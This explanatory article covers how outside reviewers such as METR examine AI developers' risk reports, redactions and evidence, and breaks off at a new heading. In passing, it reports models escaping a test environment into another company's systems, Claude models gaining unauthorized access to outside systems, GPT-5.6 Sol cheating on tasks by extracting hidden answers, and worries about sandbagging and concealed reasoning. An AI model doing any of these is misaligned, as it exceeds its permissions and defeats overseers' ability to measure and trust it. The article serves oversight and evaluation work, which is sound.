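# What outside reviewers of AI threat models are allowed to see and say

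## What an outside review of an AI threat model is

In an outside review of an AI threat model, people who do not work for an AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, examine the developer's reasoning about how its models could cause catastrophic harm. Some developers write down how their models might contribute to a disaster, gather evidence on each possibility, and explain why they judge the risk acceptable. In 2025 and 2026, a few of them let outsiders check that reasoning. The terms that the developer and reviewer agree on beforehand determine how much the reviewer can find out and how much of it the public then learns.

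### Threat models, risk reports and system cards

A threat model is a stated account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what acts, the steps they take, and the safeguards they get past. One example is a novice who uses an AI model to try to make a biological weapon. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes individuals or small groups with modest resources who attempt mass murder, and a model that raises them from novice to expert level. To cause a catastrophe, the novice has to get past the model's safeguards, turn its help into a workable plan for obtaining a pathogen, carry out the plan in a laboratory, and release the result in a way that spreads. Because every step has to succeed, good evidence that one is very hard lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe.

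The evidence differs from step to step. For the planning step, Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet; the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, give or take 13 points, and the other group 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger safeguards. A score of 70%, which is within the margin of error, would have reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it felt it could no longer rule out the need for them. It also noted that every participant hit critical failures. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February edition.

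The laboratory step is harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a multiple-choice virology test with images, compared with a human expert baseline of 22%. But Anthropic concedes that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help an attacker over months of work. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge (the ability to put theory into practice), and the company has to test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

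For safeguards, Anthropic relies largely on classifiers, separate programs that read what goes into and comes out of a model and block dangerous answers. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new, general method of getting around them. Their attempts are useful evidence of how well the classifiers work where they run. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on a large body of conversations with its contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Attacking the classifiers would not have revealed that gap, because finding it required checking where the company had switched them on.

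A threat model can also fail because harm comes by a route that nobody listed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the sufficiency of the threat modeling as a separate claim, which the company has to argue for like any other.

Developers set out this reasoning in two kinds of document. A system card is published with each new model and mainly describes what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. A risk report sets out the developer's threat models, its evidence and its conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. It says that, unlike a system card, a risk report covers security and safeguards as well as the models' properties, includes all the company's models, even those it runs only internally, and ends in an overall judgment. In February those judgments ranged from "very low" for automated research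 to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Engineers in other fields write "safety cases", arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids that term because the report describes the existing level of risk and does not argue that the company has met a level fixed in advance. Anthropic's policy contains thresholds for particular capabilities but no single overall pass mark, so a reviewer who thinks the risk is somewhat higher than the company does may have trouble saying whether the report has failed.

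### Who the reviewers are

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the virology test described above. Accenture is a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the firm's evaluation of Anthropic's models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and researches their risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards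 and Technology and tests models under agreements with developers.

These bodies are outside the developers to different degrees. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Donors fund METR, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free usage. Accenture's position is less clear, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

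### Four kinds of outside work

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assessment" loosely for work that differs a good deal in what it can prove.

In a critique, the reviewer starts from the developer's written case and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information, whether the analysis was rigorous, and whether the reviewers agreed. Separating these questions lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it. METR did something similar in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A critique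 can also change the document. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February edition, it published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated revisions to Anthropic's text.

A reviewer cannot establish from the document alone that the developer's statements of fact are true. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the document. Reviewers in that position can catch a bad inference, but they would probably miss a false statement that is consistent with everything around it.

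In testing before release, outsiders use the model itself. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Claude models, in the standard version and in one without refusals. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, but also made errors that would still stop many attackers. If a tester gets dangerous help from a model, that is strong evidence that the model can give it. Failing to get such help is weaker evidence that the model can't, because a more skilled tester, or the same tester with more time, might have succeeded. A tester who examines only the model may also miss what the surrounding software adds. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made this point at a conference covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

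Anthropic deploys its most advanced models inside the company before releasing them. A test just before public release may therefore come too late for a threat model in which the harm comes from the developer's own use of a model.

An embedded review is a review by outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic says such reviewers can watch models being trained, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. They can also compare what the company does with what it has written, which might have caught the unfiltered contractor chats earlier. The weakness is that the public may not see the evidence behind the reviewers' conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a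 majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain even with access to it.

An incident investigation begins with something that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, and METR later investigated. Investigators can establish what happened in one case, which is enough to refute a premise such as "the test environment will contain the model". One case is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because unnoticed incidents are not investigated. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, which it described in *Investigating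 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

Real projects mix these kinds of work. METR wrote its November critique during an embedded review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to four companies and presented METR's own assessment of risk rather than commenting on a developer's assessment.

### Why developers restrict access and outsiders want it

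Developers give broadly three reasons for secrecy, and some justify withholding information from a reviewer less well than others. One is that the information could help an attacker. Anthropic left details of its filter exemptions out of the public February report for this reason. That is a good reason not to publish something, but a weak one for withholding it from a biosecurity specialist who has agreed to keep it confidential.

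Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic says compute and training information is commercially sensitive, and it described its removals from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, if faster rivals make the world more dangerous, or a business reason. The public cannot tell which from the redacted text, but a reviewer who has seen the passage can at least judge whether the stated reason fits. METR did this for the 2025 pilot report and found the removals justified on balance.

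Security is the reason that most directly concerns reviewers, since anyone who holds a developer's secrets is another target for theft. METR (2026) reported two attacks on itself that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both attacks as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

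The basic case for access is that without it, a company with money at stake is the only judge of its own safety. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it proposes to let evaluators see deeply into the company and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Ajeya Cotra asks for more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then copy what works, outside scientists, who stand to gain less from speed, could join the debate over standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator is competent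 or just friendly to the company.

The disagreement is over what the public has to take on trust. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, readers must rely on both the reviewer's honesty and its judgment, in a young science where experts often differ. Cotra wants readers to have to rely only on the reviewer's honesty. But the Hugging Face investigators did not publish their prompts or code, and Cotra grants that full openness is impossible because staff time is limited and companies' intellectual property must be protected.

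### What the two sides have to agree

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, each developer and reviewer have to settle the terms between themselves:

1. Documents: whether the reviewer reads the complete risk report, a version with some passages removed, or only what the public gets.
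2. Evidence: whether the reviewer sees the underlying test records, internal data and staff, or the developer's summary of them.
3. Models: which models the reviewer may run, whether a safeguard-free version is among them, and whether the reviewer can read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.
4. Time and scope: how long the work may last, and which questions the reviewer may pursue.
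5. Publication: who reads the reviewer's text before release, what the developer may remove from it, and whether the developer may stop it from appearing at all.

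## Full, redacted and private versions of a risk report

A risk report can exist in three versions. The developer's staff write an internal version, which may include details of training and research that the company keeps secret. The developer then decides whether an outside reviewer gets the full text or a trimmed copy. For the public version, the developer redacts, or removes, passages and may write replacement text.

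Developers and reviewers have no settled names for these versions. METR, which reviewed the August 2026 report's section on automated research, wrote that Anthropic had shared a "private version" of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had reviewed another section about two weeks earlier, wrote that they had worked from the "internal" version. The two teams may well have had the same file. But an outsider can't tell from either phrase whether the reviewers' copy contained everything in the staff's copy, and a reviewer whose copy was trimmed may not know it.

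Reviewers may also see a newer draft than the public has. METR (2026) received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February, then a revision in March that was not yet public.

### What a reviewer gains from two versions

A reviewer who reads only the full version of a risk report can judge the developer's argument but cannot vouch for the public version. A reviewer who reads both can check that the developer marked every cut and that its stated reasons fit what it removed.

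Rewording is harder to spot than removal. Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but they would need both versions of the report to find a sentence that the developer made more confident for publication.

A reviewer who has both the full and redacted versions can also negotiate over the cuts by proposing a sentence that gives the public the gist of the missing text without revealing the sensitive details.

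Comparing two versions of a risk report shows a reviewer only where they differ. To find a mistake that appears in both, the reviewer has to ask for evidence from outside the report.

### The 2025 pilot review

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. On August 20 of that year, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft that showed the proposed redactions and replacement text. METR later got permission to discuss the material with the rest of its core staff.

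METR received four things without redactions:

- the risk report itself;
- a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that examines the company's own safety claims;
- sample data from the tests of the models' behavior that Anthropic had run for the Claude 4 system card;
- the internal evidence on which Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 did not reach a higher danger level for autonomy.

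METR also saw the redacted versions of the report and the internal team's review. It did not say how many passages Anthropic had withheld from the public, but it called the redactions "relatively small". It said they covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell into one of those two categories. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

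The review's most useful discovery came from a follow-up question rather than from comparing the two editions. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to rest on. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to keep damaging thoughts out of the text. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had the full report but was not allowed to ask follow-up questions would probably have missed this, because Anthropic itself had not yet found the evidence.

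METR's final review listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, compared with 17 and six in an earlier draft. The two lists do not overlap completely, since METR added some issues along the way, but Anthropic fixed many of the problems before the public saw them. The fixes improved the document, but they also left the public with a tidier picture of Anthropic's original reasoning than METR had. METR partly corrected for that by publishing the earlier totals. It rated none of the final issues as serious enough to overturn the conclusion that the risk was very low.

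### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions and supplied four tests, covering scope, justification, balance of interests and materiality. One redaction, an estimate of "effective compute", shows how the tests work.

Effective compute measures how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance if its algorithms had stayed fixed. If a company triples its computation and better algorithms make each unit twice as effective, effective compute has grown sixfold. Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute behind Opus 4. The estimate mattered because part of the company's argument was that earlier Claude models had not proved dangerous and Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. A very large increase in effective compute would have weakened that argument.

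| Test | What the reviewer judges | The compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information the developer removed, and how much | A comparison between generations of models, marked as missing in the public text |
| Justification | Whether the developer's public reason fits the passage | It fits: competitors could plausibly benefit from details of how Anthropic develops its models |
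| Balance of interests | Whether the developer's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in transparency | METR thought it appropriate to withhold the figure, but recommended a public summary of the missing information |
| Materiality | Whether the passage matters to the reviewer's assessment | It does |

On METR's recommendation, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR said this was the only redacted information that was material to its assessment. Its agreement that the low-risk conclusion also held for Opus 4.1 depended on this information.

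So a redaction can pass the first three tests and still be material, in which case the reader has to rely on the reviewer. Anthropic at first told METR only a little about how it had produced the estimate. It later explained more of the method and said whether the model's final score on a coding test matched projections from early in training, but METR still could not directly verify the figure. The public therefore knows that an estimate exists and that METR found it relevant, but no outsider has confirmed that it is right.

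As METR worded it, the materiality test covered redactions that were material to any of its "substantive disagreements" with the report. Read literally, that would exempt the compute estimate, since METR agreed with the claims that the estimate supported. METR reported it anyway, treating anything important to its assessment as material. This broader reading is better because readers need to know when a reviewer's agreement depends on secret evidence at least as much as when an objection does.

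### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One threat model in Anthropic's August 2026 report is that AI might speed up AI research so much that stronger models arrive faster than people can assess them or make them safe. The public version appeared on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, The Next Web reported. In it, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day.

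The private version was reportedly less definite. According to Brinsa's commentary on METR's work, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

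A year's worth of progress takes about 185 days at 1.97 times the old speed and about 182.5 days at exactly twice the speed. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to detect that three-day difference. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress as of October, it estimated a speedup of about 1.9 in its main analysis of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test tasks were. These figures include newer models, so they don't apply directly to the situation in July, but they show roughly how precise such measurements are.

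In Anthropic's defense, the public sentence agreed with its central estimate, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high has some reason to say "less than two". The public version also disclosed some of Anthropic's doubts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, noted that Anthropic had kept its rating of "low" for automated research with noticeably less conviction, because the models had outgrown its best tests. But the public version left out the admission that the true figure might be above two, so "not yet" sounds like a measurement when Anthropic was making a close call.

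The omission also does not seem to have protected a secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November review. If the private wording reached the public through METR, as Brinsa's account implies, then Anthropic chose not to remove it, which suggests that it could have published the same words in August. Instead, readers had only the more definite sentence for nearly twelve weeks.

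### Low risk and a crossed threshold

METR's review of November 5 found that catastrophic risk was low and that a threshold had plausibly been crossed. These findings are compatible because they concern different points on the path to harm. An early warning threshold is only useful if a developer crosses it while the danger is still small. Faster research leads to catastrophe only if it produces models capable of enormous harm and the safeguards on those models then fail. A reviewer can think these later steps unlikely for the models of July and still think that research has begun to speed up.

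A true speedup of 2.1 rather than 1.9 would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe from the July models. But if the threshold is at or near a doubling, as Anthropic's choice of a factor of two suggests, that difference would determine whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since the February report. Readers trying to apply the new threshold would have needed to know how close to it the company thought it was.

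Later evidence made it look more likely that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed. Cotra wrote that this appeared to have happened already, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Cotra was relying on METR's assessment of the company in October, so this does not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

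### Whether immaterial redactions are harmless

Because a risk report has more than one conclusion, showing that a removed passage would not have changed one of them is not enough to defend the redaction. METR read Anthropic's private doubts about the factor of two and still agreed that the risk was low, so it could honestly have certified that those doubts were immaterial to the risk. But they were close to the most important information in the section for someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

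In the arrangements so far, the developer chooses what to remove, and the reviewer states whether anything important to the report's conclusions is missing, in a notice at the head of the report called a redaction summary statement. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where the text noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a notice covers only what matters to the reviewer's conclusions, and readers may have other questions. An engineer at a rival company who wants to copy a safeguard, one of the readers Cotra has in mind, could need technical details that did not affect those conclusions.

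A reader can check some of this without seeing the missing text. If a redacted passage is supposed to support a claim, the reader can ignore it and judge whether the rest of the argument is enough. Without the compute estimate in the pilot report, the published test results still indicate that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, but the case for treating Opus 4.1 as a similar model gets weaker. This check works only for evidence in the developer's favor, because if the passage contains evidence against the claim, the public argument will still look sound. Only someone who has read the passage can rule that out, so an honest reviewer's statement about whether the redaction is material is useful even though the reader cannot verify it.

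Ten redactions may together be enough to change a report's conclusion, even if each is too small to change it alone. A reviewer who judges them one at a time could approve them all, so the reviewer should also ask whether the conclusion would still hold if all the redacted material counted against it.

A developer does not have to restore a redacted passage, even if a reviewer finds the redaction material. When Anthropic made its heavy cuts to METR's October assessment, METR could only tell readers about them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some of the removals were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. According to Brinsa, METR said this left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer in charge of its scaling policy,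 acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the company's stated grounds.

A second reader of the private text would help, as long as the developer did not choose that reader. In 2025 the other reader was Anthropic's own stress-testing team, which had access but was not independent. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows.

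## Raw evidence and the developer's own account of it

Even an unredacted risk report is the developer's own account. The developer chose which tests to mention, rounded the results, and summarized its staff's opinions in a sentence or two. To check whether the account is accurate, a reviewer needs more direct evidence of what the company measured and did.

### The ladder of evidence

Reviewers may get seven kinds of evidence, listed below roughly from those that require the most trust in the developer to those that require the least.

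| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A summary written by the developer | Contradictions, missing steps in the argument, conclusions stronger than the stated evidence | False statements that fit with everything else, and tests the summary leaves out |
| Written answers to questions | Omissions the reviewer thinks to ask about, and the facts behind vague wording | Facts nobody asked about, and mistakes the company hasn't noticed |
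| Signed attestations | Little that is new, though a named person has a reason to check before signing | Whatever the signer doesn't know |
| Staff interviews | Official answers that the people closest to the work would dispute | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |
| Internal documents | Doubts, caveats and original wording that dropped out of the summary | Anything nobody wrote down, and documents the company didn't hand over |
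| Raw transcripts and data | Miscounts, grading errors and unrepresentative examples | Flaws in the design of the test, and records missing from the batch |
| Experiments the reviewer runs | False claims about what the model can do, even if the developer sincerely believes them | How the company trained the model, and what happened inside the company |

A reviewer with access to raw evidence may still need the developer's own account. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded the cheating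 attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 had a different limit, because testing a model reveals little about how the company trained it. METR measured a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier o3. That seemed far too low for GPT-5 to pose the dangers METR had in mind: making AI researchers more than ten times faster, misleading them or sabotaging their work, or copying itself and surviving on its own.

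But a low score can also come from a model that is holding back, or from training that suppressed an ability without removing it. METR had not taken rigorous precautions against deliberate underperformance. It therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. The system card from OpenAI gives three of the assumptions, with examples of what the company asserted in support of each:

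- Training had not given GPT-5 a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
- GPT-5 was unlikely to be much better than earlier models at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research. OpenAI asserted that METR's measurements fitted the trend for the growth in effective compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
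- OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results. The company asserted that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no prompting techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

The last of these is especially useful to a reviewer with only three weeks, because OpenAI's staff would probably know if a short outside test had badly underestimated the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

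METR also looked at some of GPT-5's reasoning directly. An automated monitor checked 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. People who read some of the transcripts found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and had once correctly identified the exact task. A reviewer given only the monitor's result would not have known this.

The public got much less than METR did. METR's Lucas Sato said it had redacted further details and the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the exact wording of an assurance matters, because "no direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure, and a company can truthfully report "no known evidence" without having looked very hard.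 Readers of the system card can't tell whether OpenAI's full answers dealt with these gaps.

### A published checklist and one interview

In a June 27, 2025 post that appears in its *Updates* (2026), METR had already given its general views on what companies should disclose about risks from their models. METR (2025) reported that its staff also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At the time, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons. The checklist is narrower, since it covers facts that could make a reviewer's other evidence misleading.

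In October 2025, METR published a similar checklist that it had given Anthropic for the pilot report, but not Anthropic's answers. Besides the question about training on the chain of thought, METR asked whether anyone had seen the model, or earlier versions of it, underperform on purpose at any point in training. It also asked whether the model had unusual abilities or ways of working that METR hadn't heard about, and whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. Finally, the company had to confirm that it had shared everything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. A company that confirms this after leaving out something important has made a false statement, whereas leaving the same fact out of a report might only be an omission.

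To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare what they believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, since one person is unlikely to know about every part of a model's training. Interviewing people who had not seen the answers was still a sound design, because an employee who has read the official answer may repeat it out of loyalty or because it sounds authoritative.

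### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the same risk as the 2025 pilot report, harm from a model acting on its own. Anthropic published it on February 10, 2026, and METR officially began its review the next day. The public had seen the pilot report only after Anthropic corrected it, but could read the original version of the new report while METR was still asking questions about it.

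METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its two main objections were that Anthropic had relied on tests that the model might have recognized as tests and had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

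Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop three minor issues and to downgrade one significant issue to minor. The downgraded issue was whether any of the model's training tasks rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic had used another Claude model to scan the tasks, and wrote in its public report that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. It told METR privately that the figure was 4%, and that people had looked over the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest.

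One of the dropped issues concerned a test result that Anthropic had not reported because it thought it had failed to get the model's best performance. METR wanted the result stated, and withdrew the objection when Anthropic confirmed that performance was low. The other two issues were why the model's refusals had changed and whether its reasoning text mentioned its decisions to cheat. In these cases METR mostly accepted written statements, which is reasonable for minor issues but would be weak grounds for dropping a serious one.

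Some private answers made Anthropic's case look weaker. The company told METR that one set of experiments on the model's ability to act covertly had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. Anthropic had also argued publicly that Opus 4.5's good record counted in favor of Opus 4.6 because the two models were similar enough. After hearing privately how the training had changed, METR thought the older model's record gave no strong assurance. METR reworded this objection during publication review to reveal less about the changes, so the published version doesn't give its exact reason for doubt.

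METR applied the pilot's four redaction tests to the five missing passages and broadly approved of the cuts. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it had disclosed in correspondence. This is a gap, because a company doesn't need to redact a fact it never wrote into its report, and readers of the public text can't see that the fact was left out.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised risk report on March 3. METR reviewed the revision and published both reviews on March 12. The February review lists eight significant and fifteen minor issues. In the March review, METR removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. It also deleted one of the three entries on issues resolved privately, because Anthropic had added the missing information to the report.

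METR removed two significant issues. The first was that Anthropic had looked at too few of the training stages at which a model could pick up harmful goals. The second was that the report should have said more clearly, and ideally in a testable form, what capabilities a model would need to cause the harm in question. Of the minor issues, two were claims for which Anthropic had given no reasoning, three were about its safeguards, and one was about whether the model gave a misleading picture of its own work.

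METR kept its overall verdict and both of its main objections after the revisions. It moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four general claims, that models trained with Anthropic's methods at the time were unlikely to have dangerous goals. It stayed "uncertain" about another, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's tests.

METR (2026) recommended reading the February review, since it covers the report as METR originally received it. That is good advice for anyone judging how well Anthropic assesses its own models without help. The March review is a better guide to the corrected argument, but METR's list of removed issues quotes only Anthropic's old sentences. A reader would have to compare the two versions of the risk report to find out whether Anthropic had added evidence or just made a weaker claim.

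### "0 of 16"

In its risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff for evidence of Opus 4.6's limits. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability that those tests could no longer establish an upper limit on that ability. None of the survey's 16 participants believed that the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

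It was quoting Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which explains shortly after the quoted passage how the company got to zero. At first, eleven participants said such a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

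The first answers were public, but someone who read only the risk report would not have learned that almost a third of the participants had originally disagreed with the result. METR pointed this out in its March review, writing that the phrasing "somewhat overstates the results" and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. It rated this a minor issue.

METR learned more when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on the same survey. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up for that review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems that neither the risk report nor the system card had made clear.

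The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen participants had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16. The survey also opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing might have nudged people toward low estimates. The question was also about "modest" improvements to tools and software, but the risk report left out the word "modest", which made the result sound somewhat stronger than it was.

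The zero was also wrong, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means Anthropic inferred the sixteenth answer. METR's more accurate version was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR rated the original wording a significant issue, then removed this from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

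Even then, METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Nothing in them suggested strong pressure, but the messages themselves, or interviews with the five people, would have been better evidence. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, a larger problem that better evidence would not have fixed. If five people misunderstood the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the other, and correcting only the first group pushes the result toward zero.

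Even a perfectly run survey would have measured only opinions. METR doubted that staff could judge a model's usefulness reliably, partly because of a randomized trial it had run with experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The trial suggests that people may overestimate a model's usefulness, while METR worried that the survey's wording led staff to underestimate it, and neither bias is a good reason to trust the survey's result of zero.

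After this closer look, METR judged the argument much more harshly. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had been fairly candid about the weakness of its case. The system card called it "more tenuous than for any previous model", and the company wrote the sabotage report partly to avoid depending on such a difficult judgment.

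### Whether a developer could game the review

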